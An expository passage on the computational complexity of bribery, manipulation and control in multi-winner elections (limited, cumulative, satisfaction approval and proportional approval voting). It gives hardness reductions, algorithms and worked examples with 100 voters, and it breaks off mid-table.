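Having several seats adds little difficulty when their number, k, is fixed, because the briber can try every group of k − 1 rivals to leave ahead of p and solve Lin's problem for the remaining rivals. With three seats and ten rivals, there are 45 groups to try.

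If the number of seats can grow with the election, there are too many groups to try, and the problem becomes NP-hard. No published proof of this seems to exist, but one can be built on the clique problem, the search for a fully connected group that also made deleting parties hard. Bredereck and colleagues used it to prove hardness for committees chosen by Borda scores. Let the network have N points and the group q, and let B = q(q − 1)/2, the number of lines in such a group. The election is as follows:

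- Each point is a rival of p, and each line is a voter who supports the two rivals it connects.
- Extra voters, who each support one rival and one filler candidate with no other support, bring every rival up to N + B votes.
- Another N − q + 1 voters support p and a filler candidate.
- There are N − q + 1 seats, and the briber can buy B voters.

After B bribes, p has at most N − q + 1 + B votes. To win or tie for a seat, p can have at most N − q rivals ahead, so at least q rivals must fall to p's level. Each of them must lose at least q − 1 votes, for a total of at least q(q − 1) = 2B. A bribed ballot removes at most two votes, so all B bribed ballots must each take two votes from these q rivals. The bribed voters must therefore stand for B different lines between the q points, which is every possible line between them, so the points form a clique. Conversely, if the network contains a clique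 of q points, bribing the voters who stand for its lines puts p level with those q rivals.

The briber in this proof knows exactly how many votes each rival must lose. The hard part is choosing which rivals to defeat. With a single seat, the briber has no such choice and must defeat them all.

### Three votes each: hard even for one seat

Lin proved that with three votes per voter, the problem is NP-hard even for one seat. The proof uses exact cover, the set problem also behind the party-list result on thresholds. Here there are 3m elements and n sets of three, and a solution needs m of the sets. Each element becomes a rival candidate, and each set becomes a voter who supports its three elements. Additional voters bring every element up to n + 1 votes. Each of them supports at most two elements and gives any other votes to filler candidates. The preferred candidate p has n − m votes, and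 the briber can buy m voters.

With m bribes, p reaches n votes, so each of the 3m rivals must lose at least one. This is possible only if each bribed voter's original ballot names three rivals and no two of these ballots name the same rival, so the bought ballots form an exact cover. Adding k − 1 candidates who are far ahead of everyone else gives an election with k seats, only one of which is contested. The proof therefore covers limited voting with three votes and four or more seats, and block voting for three seats.

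| Votes per voter | Fixed number of seats | Any number of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2 | polynomial | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Ballots with two names lead to matching problems, which have fast algorithms, but the corresponding problems for groups of three are NP-hard. *Complexity of Conformant Election Manipulation* (2023) shows the same boundary for a briber who can only ask voters to copy a ballot already in the election. For one seat, that problem is solvable in polynomial time with two votes per voter and NP-complete with three.

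All the hard cases require many candidates. With ten candidates, including p, and three votes per voter, there are only 84 kinds of full ballot that leave p out. These are the only ballots worth buying as long as enough of them remain, since a new vote for p improves p's position against every rival. The briber only has to decide how many ballots of each kind to buy, which is a small integer program even with a million voters. This kind of hardness therefore gives no real protection to a council ward with ten candidates.

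### Paying for each vote moved

If the briber pays for each change separately, the natural change under limited voting is to move a vote from one candidate to another. A voter who has used all v votes can't add one for p without withdrawing another, and a vote that is withdrawn but not recast is wasted.

Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon studied bribery that moves a voter's approval from one candidate to another under approval voting, where voters may approve any number of candidates and the k candidates with the most approvals win. When every move costs one unit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The algorithm guesses a final total T for the preferred candidate p and leaves the k − 1 strongest rivals alone. While any other rival has more than T approvals, it moves one of that rival's approvals to p. This is always possible because a rival with more approvals than p must have a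 supporter who doesn't approve p. If none of these other rivals is above T and p is still losing, the algorithm can make any move that gives p an approval.

Moving an approval doesn't change the length of the ballot, so the same algorithm works under limited voting for every v. The jumps in difficulty at two and three votes therefore come from buying whole ballots. When the briber pays a unit price for each change, they gain nothing from finding ballots that support several rivals at once.

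The problem becomes hard again when moves have individual prices. The proof starts from the question of whether a network of n points, each with three lines, contains h points with no line between any two of them. Each point is a candidate, and each line is a voter who approves its two ends and charges one unit per move. Other voters give every point another 3h approvals but charge more than the budget for any move. Every point then has 3h + 3 approvals, and p has none. The budget is 3h, and there are n − h + 1 seats.

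For p to win a seat, h of the points must drop to p's number of approvals. Since p can reach at most 3h approvals, each of these points must lose three, and all 3h moves that the budget allows must go to p. No line can connect two of these points, because its voter would have to move both approvals to p, and a voter can approve p only once. In the original proof, the expensive voters approve every point. They could instead each approve one point and one filler, so the problem with priced moves is already hard with two votes per voter.

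Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for moving approvals can guarantee a bribe within any constant factor of the cheapest, even if approvals can only be moved to the preferred candidate p. Adding approvals at individual prices is easy because the briber buys the cheapest ones for p. Deleting approvals is also easy because the briber can calculate the cost of bringing down each rival separately and choose the cheapest. Moving approvals is harder because one cheap move can block a more useful one on the same ballot.

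With one seat, whole-ballot bribery under approval voting is NP-complete. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra found that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when adding or removing each approval on a ballot has its own price. The briber can then buy approvals for p separately from the removal of rivals' approvals.

Priced moves are also manageable with few candidates. The briber tries every committee that includes p, of which there are only 36 with ten candidates and three seats, and every possible total for the committee's weakest member. For each combination, solving a minimum-cost flow problem gives the cheapest moves that leave every member with at least that total and everyone else with at most that total.

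Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek show that the margin under approval voting, the smallest number of added, removed or moved approvals that changes the result, can also be computed in polynomial time. They also show that a single such change replaces at most one member of the committee. Rewriting a whole ballot with v votes can replace up to v members, because at most v candidates lose a vote and at most v gain one. Under block voting, one ballot could replace the whole committee if every race were close enough.

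A result with a small margin may still be unlikely to change through random errors. For approval voting, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek also give a polynomial-time method for computing the probability that randomly adding, or randomly removing, a given number of approvals changes the outcome. An election official can use it to tell whether a result that could change is likely to.

### Ranked ballots

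If voters rank the candidates and the top v places each earn one vote, the briber can pay to swap neighbouring candidates. Elkind and colleagues examined this for a single seat. The problem is solvable in polynomial time with one vote per voter and NP-complete with two or more. With three or more votes, it remains NP-complete even if every swap costs 0, 1 or 2. Shift bribery, which only moves the preferred candidate p up the ranking, is polynomial for any number of votes. Swap bribery is hard because the briber can also rearrange the rivals, choosing which one drops out of the top v places and which one takes p's place on a ballot that p doesn't join.

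For committees chosen by Borda scores, even shift bribery is hard, as the first section described. Moving p up several places on one ballot takes a point from every rival that p passes, so a single purchase again affects several rivals. Bredereck and colleagues show that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of voters, so it remains difficult with few voters, even when there is a single seat and each shift costs one unit.

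Having few voters does make the problem easier if each voter charges a flat fee for any shift. The briber can then move p to the top of every bought ballot, so it is enough to try every set of voters, and ten voters form only 1,024 sets. With arbitrary prices and few voters, an algorithm can still find a bribe within any chosen percentage of the cheapest. When every shift costs one unit, finding the cheapest bribe exactly is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates.

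These results for few voters and few candidates partly extend to the Chamberlin–Courant rule, under which each voter is represented by the committee member they rank highest and the committee with the best total score wins. Finding that committee is NP-hard, so the bribery problem is hard even with a budget of zero.

### Keeping a candidate out

When there is one seat and every voter costs one unit to bribe, stopping a candidate w from winning is computationally easy, however many votes each voter has. Lin's algorithm tries to make each rival in turn overtake w. It first buys voters who support w but not the rival, since bribing each of them can close the gap by two votes. It then buys voters who support both or neither, since bribing each of them can close the gap by one. The other candidates' totals don't matter, because w loses as soon as one rival is ahead.

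With k seats, the briber must choose which k rivals will overtake w. Meir and colleagues show how much harder this can be by replacing every ballot with its opposite, which has votes for exactly the candidates the voter left out. This reverses the order of the totals, so keeping w off a committee of k out of m candidates is the same problem as getting w onto a committee of m − k in the new election. The opposite of a block ballot with k votes is a block ballot with m − k votes, and changing one ballot changes one opposite ballot. Apart from ties, getting a candidate in and keeping one out are therefore equally hard under block voting when the number of seats is unrestricted.

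Meir and colleagues studied control, where an organiser adds or removes voters. The organiser's problem can be solved in polynomial time under SNTV but is NP-complete under block voting, even if the organiser only wants to get one candidate in or keep one out. Adding a block ballot for a candidate p may also help several of p's rivals, whereas an SNTV ballot for p helps only p.

If the briber pays for individual approvals, the destructive problem is easy again under approval voting. *On the Complexity of Destructive Bribery in Approval-Based Multi-winner Voting* (Yang, 2020) shows that even the problem of keeping out a whole group of candidates can be solved in polynomial time, whether the briber adds or deletes approvals.

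### Electorates with a left and a right

The hard instances above use voters whose choices follow no pattern. Real voters often support candidates who are politically close to each other. Researchers model this by placing the candidates on a line from left to right and assuming that each voter approves consecutive candidates. Many hard voting problems become easy to solve under this assumption, so bribery might become easier too.

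*Bribery Can Get Harder in Structured Multiwinner Approval Election* (Kusek, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) shows that bribery sometimes becomes harder when the election is structured. In one setting, the candidates have a fixed order, and each ballot must still approve an unbroken stretch of them after the bribe. In another, the voters have a fixed order, and each candidate's supporters form an unbroken stretch of it. In the table of results, a "move to p" must transfer an approval to the preferred candidate, while a "free move" may transfer it to any candidate.

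| What the briber pays for | Unrestricted ballots | Candidates on a line | Voters on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added approvals, any prices | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Deleted approvals, equal prices | polynomial | open | polynomial |
| Deleted approvals, individual prices | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Moves to p, equal prices | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
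| Moves to p, individual prices | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Free moves, equal prices | polynomial | NP-complete | open |
| Free moves, individual prices | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Deleting approvals becomes hard because a briber who removes an approval from the middle of a ballot must also remove everything to its left or everything to its right. The proof uses voters whose stretch of approvals runs from a candidate representing a set to a candidate representing one of its elements. The briber must delete the approvals in between, which is free, but must also pay to delete one of the two ends. Choosing which end to delete on every ballot amounts to finding an exact cover. The proof requires some deletions to be free and others to be impossible, and Kusek and colleagues expect the case of equal prices to be difficult to settle.

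Moves to p become easier for the opposite reason. A voter can move an approval to p only if p is right next to the voter's stretch of approved candidates, and only the approval at the far end can move without leaving a gap. Each voter therefore has at most one possible move, so two useful moves can't compete for the same ballot, which is what made priced moves hard. The published algorithm for candidates on a line chooses rivals by the same greedy step as the shift bribery algorithm, and dynamic programming repairs it in the same way.

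Limited voting fits this model closely. If every voter must use all v votes, each ballot is a block of v neighbouring candidates, and a single move can only shift the block one place left or right. This greatly restricts the briber. The restriction makes sense if voters won't accept a ballot with a gap in it, but a voter who sells a vote may not care whether the ballot looks consistent. A briber dealing with such voters can ignore the line, and the results for unrestricted ballots apply.

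## Cumulative voting

Under cumulative voting, each voter has several points and may put more than one, or all of them, on a single candidate. The k candidates with the highest totals win. Illinois elected its House of Representatives this way from 1870 to 1980, with three seats in each district and three points per voter. Seven US states require companies to use it for board elections, and by 2012 more than fifty American local governments had adopted it after lawsuits under the Voting Rights Act. Many of those suits challenged block voting, under which a united majority can take every seat. Cumulative voting lets a minority put all its points on one candidate, which is called plumping. If every voter plumps, the result is the same as under the single non-transferable vote (SNTV).

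### The election with 100 voters

Suppose each of the 100 voters has three points. The 20 supporters of p give all their points to p, for a total of 60. Party A's 80 voters give one point to each of the party's three candidates, so each candidate has 80. Each bribed Party A voter moves all three points to p, so p gains three and each rival loses one. Five bribes tie all four candidates at 75, and a sixth puts p ahead by 78 to 74, whereas four bribes were enough under SNTV.

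The two extra bribes are needed because party A's voters split their points. If they plumped too, with 27 voters for a₁, 27 for a₂ and 26 for a₃, the totals would be 81, 81 and 78. Bribing a supporter of a₃ would then close the gap by six points, and four bribes would put p ahead of a₃ by 72 to 66. This is the SNTV election with every total multiplied by three. When the voters split their points, each bribe closes the gap by only four, because two of the three points the bribed voter withdraws come from a₁ and a₂, whom p doesn't need to beat. After six bribes, p has overtaken all three rivals.

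Party A's totals are almost the same in the two cases, but the margin of victory is six ballots in one and four in the other. An auditor therefore can't compute the margin from the totals alone.

If the briber pays for each point moved, the best plan is to move points from a₃ to p. Each move narrows the 20-point gap by two, so the briber needs 11 moves. These involve 11 voters, since each ballot has only one point for a₃. The cheapest whole-ballot bribe involves six voters but moves 18 points.

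### Buying whole ballots

A briber who has paid for a whole ballot should always put all the ballot's points on p, since a point left on another candidate can only help a rival. The briber therefore only has to choose which voters to buy, and can try every set of voters when there are few.

With many voters, this choice can be hard. The literature doesn't seem to treat whole-ballot bribery under cumulative voting, but the arguments for limited voting carry over. For three points per voter, Lin's exact-cover proof needs only new point totals if we use the version where every element belongs to exactly three sets. The preferred candidate p starts with no points. Extra voters, who each give one point to an element and two to a filler candidate, bring each of the 3m elements up to 3m + 1 points. After m bribes p has at most 3m points, so every element must lose at least one. The bribed voters'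 original ballots contain only 3m points in total, so they must form an exact cover. The proof extends to k seats as before, and if voters have more than three points, the extra points can go to fillers.

The problem is solvable in polynomial time when each voter has two points, the number of seats is fixed and every voter costs one unit. Lin's method for two votes represents each ballot as a line between two rivals. A cumulative ballot may also give both points to one rival, which adds a line from that rival to itself, and matching algorithms can handle such lines. If the number of seats can grow, the clique proof from the previous section shows that the problem is NP-hard. A bribed voter now gives p two points instead of one, so every rival must start with B more points, where B is the number of voters the briber can buy.

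The difficulty therefore rises with the number of points exactly as it rose with the number of votes under limited voting.

This hardness gives an election little protection, because a simple greedy method buys at most twice as many voters as necessary. The briber keeps buying whichever voter gives p the fewest points, and stops when p wins. Suppose the cheapest bribe buys b voters. The first b greedy purchases give p at least as many points as the cheapest bribe would. The cheapest bribe also takes points from rivals, but a ballot can't take more points from one rival than it adds to p, so another b purchases are enough to compensate. In the election with 100 voters, the greedy method finds the optimum of six.

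As under limited voting, having few candidates removes the hardness altogether. With ten candidates and three points, there are only 220 different ballots.

### Buying one point at a time

*Nonuniform Bribery* (Faliszewski, 2007) lets every voter set a separate price for moving a point from any candidate to any other. A voter who likes a and b almost equally might charge little to move a point between them but never agree to give one to c. The briber can also use the prices to restrict their own bribes. For example, a briber who doesn't want anyone to notice purchases for p can price every move to p above the budget and try to win by spreading points more evenly among p's rivals.

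In this model each voter has a number of points and can give any one candidate only up to a fixed cap. The rule is limited voting if the cap is one and cumulative voting if the cap equals the number of points. Faliszewski shows that for one seat the cheapest bribe can be found in time polynomial in the size of the election and the number of points per voter.

The algorithm treats the points as units flowing through a network from a source to a sink, where each connection has a capacity and a price per unit. It tests one final total T for p at a time.

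1. Each voter's points leave the source and arrive at the candidates who hold them now.
2. From there, each point either stays with its candidate for free or moves to another candidate at the voter's price.
3. The points then collect at the candidates. The cap limits how many one voter can send to one candidate.
4. Each candidate's points run into the sink through a connection with capacity T, so nobody can finish with more than T. Every unit that arrives through a rival's connection costs more than any possible bribe.

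Because of the last charge, the cheapest flow sends as many points as possible to p. If p receives T points, no other candidate has more, and the rest of the flow's cost is the price of the bribe. The algorithm repeats this for every possible T and keeps the cheapest result. If voters may leave points unused, Faliszewski adds a dummy candidate to collect them.

The method extends to a fixed number of seats by again trying every group of k − 1 rivals who may stay ahead of p and removing the limit of T on their connections. The election with 100 voters has only three such groups. With a price of one unit per point, the answer is the 11 moves found above.

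The algorithm doesn't work when voters have weights. In *Manipulation of Elections* (Faliszewski, 2008), a voter of weight 5 counts as five identical voters but cannot split that weight. The problem is then NP-complete even with one point per voter. The proof uses a briber who will not buy votes for p and must rearrange the rivals' votes, which come in blocks of different sizes.

Company elections are weighted, since shareholders own different numbers of shares. But under cumulative voting shareholders can divide their votes as they like, so the network can treat a large shareholder as a voter with many points. There may be billions of points, which makes it slow to test every T. With one seat at stake, or with a given group of rivals allowed to stay ahead, the lowest cost is a convex function of T, so once it starts to rise it never falls again. The algorithm can therefore find the best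 T in a few dozen tests.

If the number of seats can grow, there are too many groups of rivals to try, and the complexity depends on where the points may go. If they may only move to p, the problem can still be solved in time polynomial in the number of points, even with individual prices. A cumulative voter can move every point to p, so each point behaves like a separate SNTV voter with its own price, and the dynamic program for SNTV finds the optimum. The same problem is NP-hard under limited voting with two votes per voter, because a voter who supports two rivals can move only one vote to p.

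If points may go anywhere and each move has its own price, the problem is NP-hard even with one point per voter. The proof uses the set cover problem, which asks whether h sets from a list can together contain every element. Each element is a rival one point ahead of p, and each set is a rival level with p. For each element, one voter will move a point from it to any set that contains it, for one unit. All other moves are too expensive. Every such move puts a set ahead of p, so if only h rivals may finish ahead, the briber must send all the points to the same h sets. Leaving an element ahead also uses up one of the h places, so it is never better than choosing a set that contains it.

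When every move costs one unit, the briber never needs to move points to candidates outside the coalition they support. The short algorithm for winning s seats for a coalition under SNTV therefore also works here, with points in place of voters.

### One voter with many points

Researchers first compared cumulative voting with other committee rules by studying manipulation, where one voter who knows all the other ballots looks for the most useful ballot to cast. In *Multi-Winner Elections* (2007), Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar assume that this voter assigns a value to each candidate, and ask whether the voter can get a committee elected whose total value reaches a given level, with ties broken against the voter. They found polynomial-time algorithms for this problem under SNTV, block voting and approval voting, but proved it NP-complete under cumulative voting.

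Under the first three rules, a ballot can add at most one vote to a candidate's total, so it can change the result only for candidates on the edge of winning. The voter supports the most valuable of those candidates. Under cumulative voting, the voter can also help candidates who are far behind by giving them several votes, and the number needed depends on how far behind they are.

For example, suppose there are three seats, and three candidates of no value to the voter have 10 points each. Candidate x has 5 points and a value of 10 to the voter, while y and z have 6 points and a value of 7 each. The voter has 10 points to give, and a candidate needs 11 to be sure of a seat. Electing x takes 6 points and leaves too few to elect anyone else, for a total value of 10. Electing y and z takes 5 points each, for a total value of 14. The best choice therefore leaves out x, even though x has the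 highest value both overall and per point needed.

Choosing among candidates with different costs and values is the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The hardness proof turns each item into a candidate who needs exactly as many points as the item weighs.

Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2008), in *A Broader Picture of the Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections*, showed that this hardness disappears if the voter only wants to get as many members of a favoured group elected as possible. For the group to win t of the k seats, its t strongest members must overtake the (k − t + 1)-th strongest candidate outside the group, so that at most k − t others win. The voter adds up the points these members lack and checks whether the ballot has enough. This is easy because the voter values all favourites equally and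 can always support those who need the fewest points. Getting one candidate elected and keeping one out are special cases.

Meir and colleagues point out that even with unequal values, manipulation takes polynomial time when the number of points is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the election. The voter can then build a table of the best result for each number of points spent. A ballot with three or four points therefore offers no protection against manipulation. A shareholder with a million points doesn't face a hard problem either, especially since company board elections usually have few candidates.

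A group of manipulators can pool its points and use the same method to get its favourites elected. So can a briber who wants a given number of seats for a coalition. As with a single candidate, the only hard part is choosing which ballots to buy. The briber can then remove those ballots from the count, pool their points and immediately check whether the coalition can win enough seats.

### When the organiser changes the election

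Meir and colleagues also compared the four rules on control.

| | SNTV | Block voting | Approval voting | Cumulative voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, candidates with different values | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Manipulation for one candidate or a group of favourites | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Adding or removing voters | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
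| Adding or removing candidates | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial | not defined |

Unlike manipulation, control by adding or removing voters is NP-complete under cumulative voting even if the organiser only cares about one candidate. The proof for removing voters encodes approval ballots as cumulative ballots. Every voter has as many points as there are candidates in the approval election, gives one to each approved candidate, and spreads the rest over dummy candidates, none of whom gets more than one point. Two further voters each give one point to every real candidate, which keeps the dummies out of contention. The organiser then faces the same problem as under approval voting, which is NP-complete even with one seat.

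The effect of adding or removing candidates isn't defined for cumulative voting because a ballot doesn't show where a voter's points would go if a candidate dropped out. The organiser would need a separate ballot from each voter for every possible set of candidates. Under approval voting, removing one candidate leaves the other candidates' totals unchanged, so the organiser can easily work out the best removal.

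### Splitting a point equally

Satisfaction approval voting is a simple form of cumulative voting. Each voter has one point, which is split equally among the candidates they approve. If party A's 80 voters approve all three of its candidates, each candidate gets 26⅔ points, and p gets 20 points from the voters who approve only p. These totals are one third of those in the three-point election.

With approval ballots, the briber can add, delete or move approvals. The table shows how many changes are needed for p to win a seat outright, compared with ordinary approval voting, where every approval is worth a full point.

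| What the briber pays for | Approval voting | Satisfaction approval voting |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ballots | 31 | 6 |
| Added approvals | 61 | 21 |
| Deleted approvals | 61 | 21 |
| Moved approvals | 31 | 11 |

Adding p to one of party A's ballots splits the ballot's point into quarters instead of thirds. Candidate p gains a quarter of a point and each of the three rivals loses a twelfth, so four totals change. Deleting a₃ from one of the original ballots takes a third of a point from a₃ and gives a₁ and a₂ an extra sixth each. Under ordinary approval voting, adding or deleting an approval changes only one total.

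These side effects make the problem much harder to solve exactly. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon prove that adding, deleting and moving approvals are all NP-hard under satisfaction approval voting, even when every change costs one unit. Adding and moving remain NP-hard if the briber may add approvals only for p or move them only to p. Under ordinary approval voting, all of these problems can be solved in polynomial time when every change costs one unit.

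Moving an approval doesn't change the length of a ballot, so it affects only two candidates' totals. The problem is still hard because a move is worth more on a short ballot than on a long one, and p can appear on each ballot only once. The proof again uses exact cover, with 3m elements and sets of three elements each. This time the sets are the candidates, and each element is a voter who approves the three sets that contain it. Other voters bring every set to just under m + 1 points, and they approve so many candidates that moving their approvals has almost no effect.

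The briber can afford 3m moves, which bring p to m points if all are on short ballots. To win a seat, p must catch up with m of the sets, and each of those sets must lose all three of its approvals on short ballots. Since each short ballot can give p only one approval, no two of the m sets can share an element, so they form an exact cover. If there is no exact cover, p can't win a seat even with many times the budget, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the optimum within any constant factor unless P = NP.

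The first section mentioned a factor of two for a briber who adds approvals only for p. It comes from the same argument as for whole cumulative ballots, a technique that Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon take from earlier work by Elkind and others. The argument works because adding p to a ballot never takes more points from a rival than it gives p. If a ballot approves s candidates, p gains 1/(s + 1) and each of those candidates loses 1/(s(s + 1)). The briber first buys the additions that give p the most points for the budget, then does the same again with an equal budget.

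The factor-of-two guarantee also holds if every addition costs one unit and the briber may add approvals for any candidate. Adding another candidate to a ballot that lacks p is never better than adding p, and adding another candidate to a ballot that already includes p only reduces p's share. The guarantee does not hold if prices differ, as noted in the first section.

The argument also fails for deleting and moving approvals. Deleting a rival's approval may take much more from that rival than it gives p, so a second round of purchases may not make up for points that the cheapest bribe would have taken from rivals. With individual prices, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant factor for deletions unless P = NP. Two plans for moving approvals may each be possible alone but not together, because both may give p an approval on the same ballot. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon leave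 open whether a constant factor is possible when every move costs one unit and approvals may move to any candidate.

All the versions with equal prices are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates, so a computer can again solve the problem for an election with ten candidates.

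## Proportional approval voting

Satisfaction approval voting divides each voter's point among all the candidates they approve, including those who lose. Proportional approval voting (PAV) reduces a voter's influence only when candidates they approve win seats. A voter who approves j members of a committee adds

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j

to the committee's score, and the committee of k candidates with the highest total wins. Yang traces the rule to work that the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele published in 1895.

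Proportional approval voting scores whole committees, not individual candidates, so a briber can no longer compare p's total with each rival's. How much an approval for p adds to the score of a committee containing p depends on how many of its other members the voter approves.

### Party lists and the D'Hondt method

On party-list ballots, PAV gives the D'Hondt result as long as each party has at least k candidates. A party with v voters and s seats contributes v(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s) points to the PAV score, and one more seat would add v/(s + 1). These gains are v, v/2, v/3 and so on, the same quotients that D'Hondt compares to give seats to the k largest. A party's quotients shrink as it wins seats, so the k largest also produce the highest possible PAV score. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek describe PAV as a generalisation of D'Hondt. Under PAV, voters can also approve candidates from several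 parties.

In the election with 100 voters, party A's quotients are 80, 40 and 26⅔, and p's is 20. Party A wins all three seats.

### The election with 100 voters

The committee of a₁, a₂ and a₃ scores 80 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 146.67. If p replaces a₃, party A's voters contribute 80 × 1.5 = 120 points and p's supporters contribute 20, for a total of 140. The briber has to close a gap of 6.67 points.

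Suppose the briber pays x of party A's voters to approve only p. The other 80 − x voters already have a₁ and a₂ on the committee, so electing a₃ as well adds (80 − x)/3 points. Electing p instead adds 20 + x. For p to win the seat, the briber needs

(80 − x)/3 < 20 + x,

which means x > 5. Five bribes produce a tie at 25 points each, and the sixth gives p the seat.

Now suppose the briber can only add an approval for p to party A's ballots. The x bribed voters approve all four candidates, so they have three approved members, and contribute the same score, whether a₃ or p takes the last seat. The other 80 − x party A voters still add 1/3 each for a₃, and p's original supporters still add 20 for p. So p wins the seat if (80 − x)/3 < 20, which requires 21 added approvals.

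| What the briber pays for | Ballot after the bribe | Points gained on a₃ | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ballots | p | 4/3 | 6 |
| Added approvals | a₁, a₂, a₃, p | 1/3 | 21 |
| Deleted approvals | a₁, a₂ | 1/3 | 21 |
| Moved approvals | a₁, a₂, p | 2/3 | 11 |

A rewritten ballot is worth four times as much as an added approval. It takes away the third of a point that the voter was giving a₃ and gives p a full point, because p is now the only winner this voter approves. An added approval leaves the support for a₃ in place and gives p only a third of a point, because PAV gives less weight to each additional winner a voter approves, and this voter already has a₁ and a₂.

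These four numbers match those under satisfaction approval voting only because party A has exactly as many candidates as there are seats. If party A nominated six candidates, satisfaction approval voting would give each of them 13⅓ points, and p would win a seat without any bribe. Under PAV, p would still need six bribed ballots.

### A bought ballot may need a second name

Under PAV, a briber who buys a whole ballot may need to use it to support another candidate besides p, because p may be able to win only together with a particular partner. This never helps the briber under limited or cumulative voting.

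Suppose candidates p, x, y and z compete for two seats. Six voters approve p and y, six approve p and z, six approve x and y, and six approve x and z. Another four, the only voters who will take bribes, approve just y. The committee of y and z wins with 28 points, while the committee of p and x scores 24. The other four committees lose points because six voters approve both members of each, and a voter's second approved member adds only half a point. The best of these, p with y and x with y, score 25.

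If the briber pays two of the four voters to approve only p, the committees {p, x} and {y, z} tie at 26. If the same two voters approve both p and x, {p, x} scores 27 and wins outright. With ballots for p alone, the briber would have to pay a third voter to avoid the tie.

A briber therefore has to decide which committee p should join as well as which ballots to buy. Adding an approval for x can also backfire, because it helps any rival committee that includes x but not p.

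### Finding the winners is already hard

Adding up votes is enough to find the winners under limited or cumulative voting. Under PAV, the obvious method is to score every committee. Whether a fast method existed was an open question until *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2014) proved that finding a winning committee is NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard even if every voter approves only two candidates.

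As with limited voting, the proof starts from the question of whether a network contains t points with no line between any two of them. Each point becomes a candidate, and each line becomes a voter who approves its two ends. Let d be the largest number of lines at any point. Each point with fewer than d lines gets extra voters, each of whom approves that point and a dummy candidate whom nobody else approves, so that every point has exactly d approvals. There are t seats.

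Each member adds at most d to a committee's score, so a committee of t members scores at most d × t. It reaches that score only if no voter approves two of its members, because a voter's second approved member adds only half as much as the first. A committee therefore scores d × t exactly when its members are t points with no line between any two of them.

The same proof shows that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of seats, k. The number of possible committees among m candidates grows roughly like m to the power k, and an exact algorithm's running time probably can't avoid growth of this kind. This matters little when k is small. With 100 candidates and three seats, there are 161,700 committees, which a computer can score quickly. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for some structured electorates, and approximation algorithms for the general case. An approximate answer is of limited use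 to an auditor, though, because a committee with a nearly optimal score may have different members from the winning one.

### Checking whether a bribe worked

Because finding the winners is hard, the bribery problem is also hard, even if the briber has no money. Yang's proof uses a network in which every point has exactly d lines. For each line, two voters approve the candidates at its two ends. Another 2d − 1 voters in total approve only candidate p. The election has k seats.

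- If the network has k points with no line between them, those points form a committee with 2dk points. Any committee that includes p scores at most 2d(k − 1) + 2d − 1, which is one less, so p doesn't get a seat.
- If it has no such k points, every committee without p contains two connected members. Removing one of them costs at most 2d − 1 points, because two of that member's 2d supporters also approve the other. Adding p brings back 2d − 1. So p belongs to at least one of the winning committees.

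Finding out whether p already has a seat therefore requires deciding whether the network contains k points with no links between them. This also rules out approximation, because an algorithm that guaranteed a bribe within some fixed factor of the cheapest would have to return zero whenever p already had a seat, and so would solve the same hard problem.

For most rules, the bribery problem belongs to NP because anyone can check a proposed bribe by running the voting rule on the new ballots. Under PAV that check is hard, because showing that p has a seat can require showing that no better committee exists, and nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of that. Aziz and colleagues showed that deciding whether p has a seat is coNP-hard even when there are no manipulators. (The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers are quick to check.) The constructive bribery problem is therefore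 not in NP unless NP and coNP are the same class, which few theorists expect.

With a fixed number of seats, this obstacle disappears, because a computer can score every committee. Choosing the bribe is still hard, because PAV with one seat is ordinary approval voting, under which buying whole ballots is NP-complete.

Aziz and colleagues also studied a single voter who knows all the other ballots and wants the best committee for themselves. Under PAV, such a voter can gain by leaving out a favourite who will win anyway. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are sure of two of the three seats, and b trails c by half a point for the third. A voter who likes a₁, a₂ and b gives b only a third of a point by approving all three, but a full point, and so the seat, by approving b alone.

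Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the voter's most valuable ballot. This result doesn't show whether the difficulty lies in choosing a ballot or in working out who wins. Aziz and colleagues conjecture that getting one particular candidate elected is hard for a single voter even in elections whose winners are easy to compute.

### How many approvals would change the result

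Under approval voting, it is easy to compute how many approvals someone would have to add, remove or move to change the set of winning committees. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek prove that this is NP-hard under PAV for all three kinds of change. Their proof covers all unit-decreasing Thiele rules, in which a voter's first approved committee member counts 1, the second counts less, and later ones count no more than the second. These rules include the Chamberlin–Courant rule for approval ballots, under which only the first approved member counts, but not approval voting, under which every approved member counts 1.

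The proof uses exact cover again. Each set becomes a candidate, and an equal number of seats and default candidates makes up a default committee that wins at first. The paper gives an example with six elements and the sets S₁ = {1, 2, 3}, S₂ = {3, 4, 5}, S₃ = {4, 5, 6} and S₄ = {2, 3, 4}. Two sets, S₁ and S₃, cover every element once. There are two seats, the set candidates are a₁ to a₄, and the default committee is b₁ and b₂. Under PAV the voters are as follows:

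- One voter for each element approves the sets that contain it. The voters for elements 1 to 3 also approve b₁, and the others also approve b₂.
- For every pair of a set candidate and a default candidate, six voters approve both.
- For every set candidate, twelve voters approve only that candidate.
- Two voters approve only b₁.

The groups of six stop the two kinds of candidate from winning together, because any mixed committee loses at least three points to voters who approve both its members. The groups of twelve make up for the fact that there are more set candidates than default candidates. The real contest is between the default committee and pairs of sets. One approval for b₁ can now move to a₁:

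| Committee | Score before | Score after the move |
|---|---|---|
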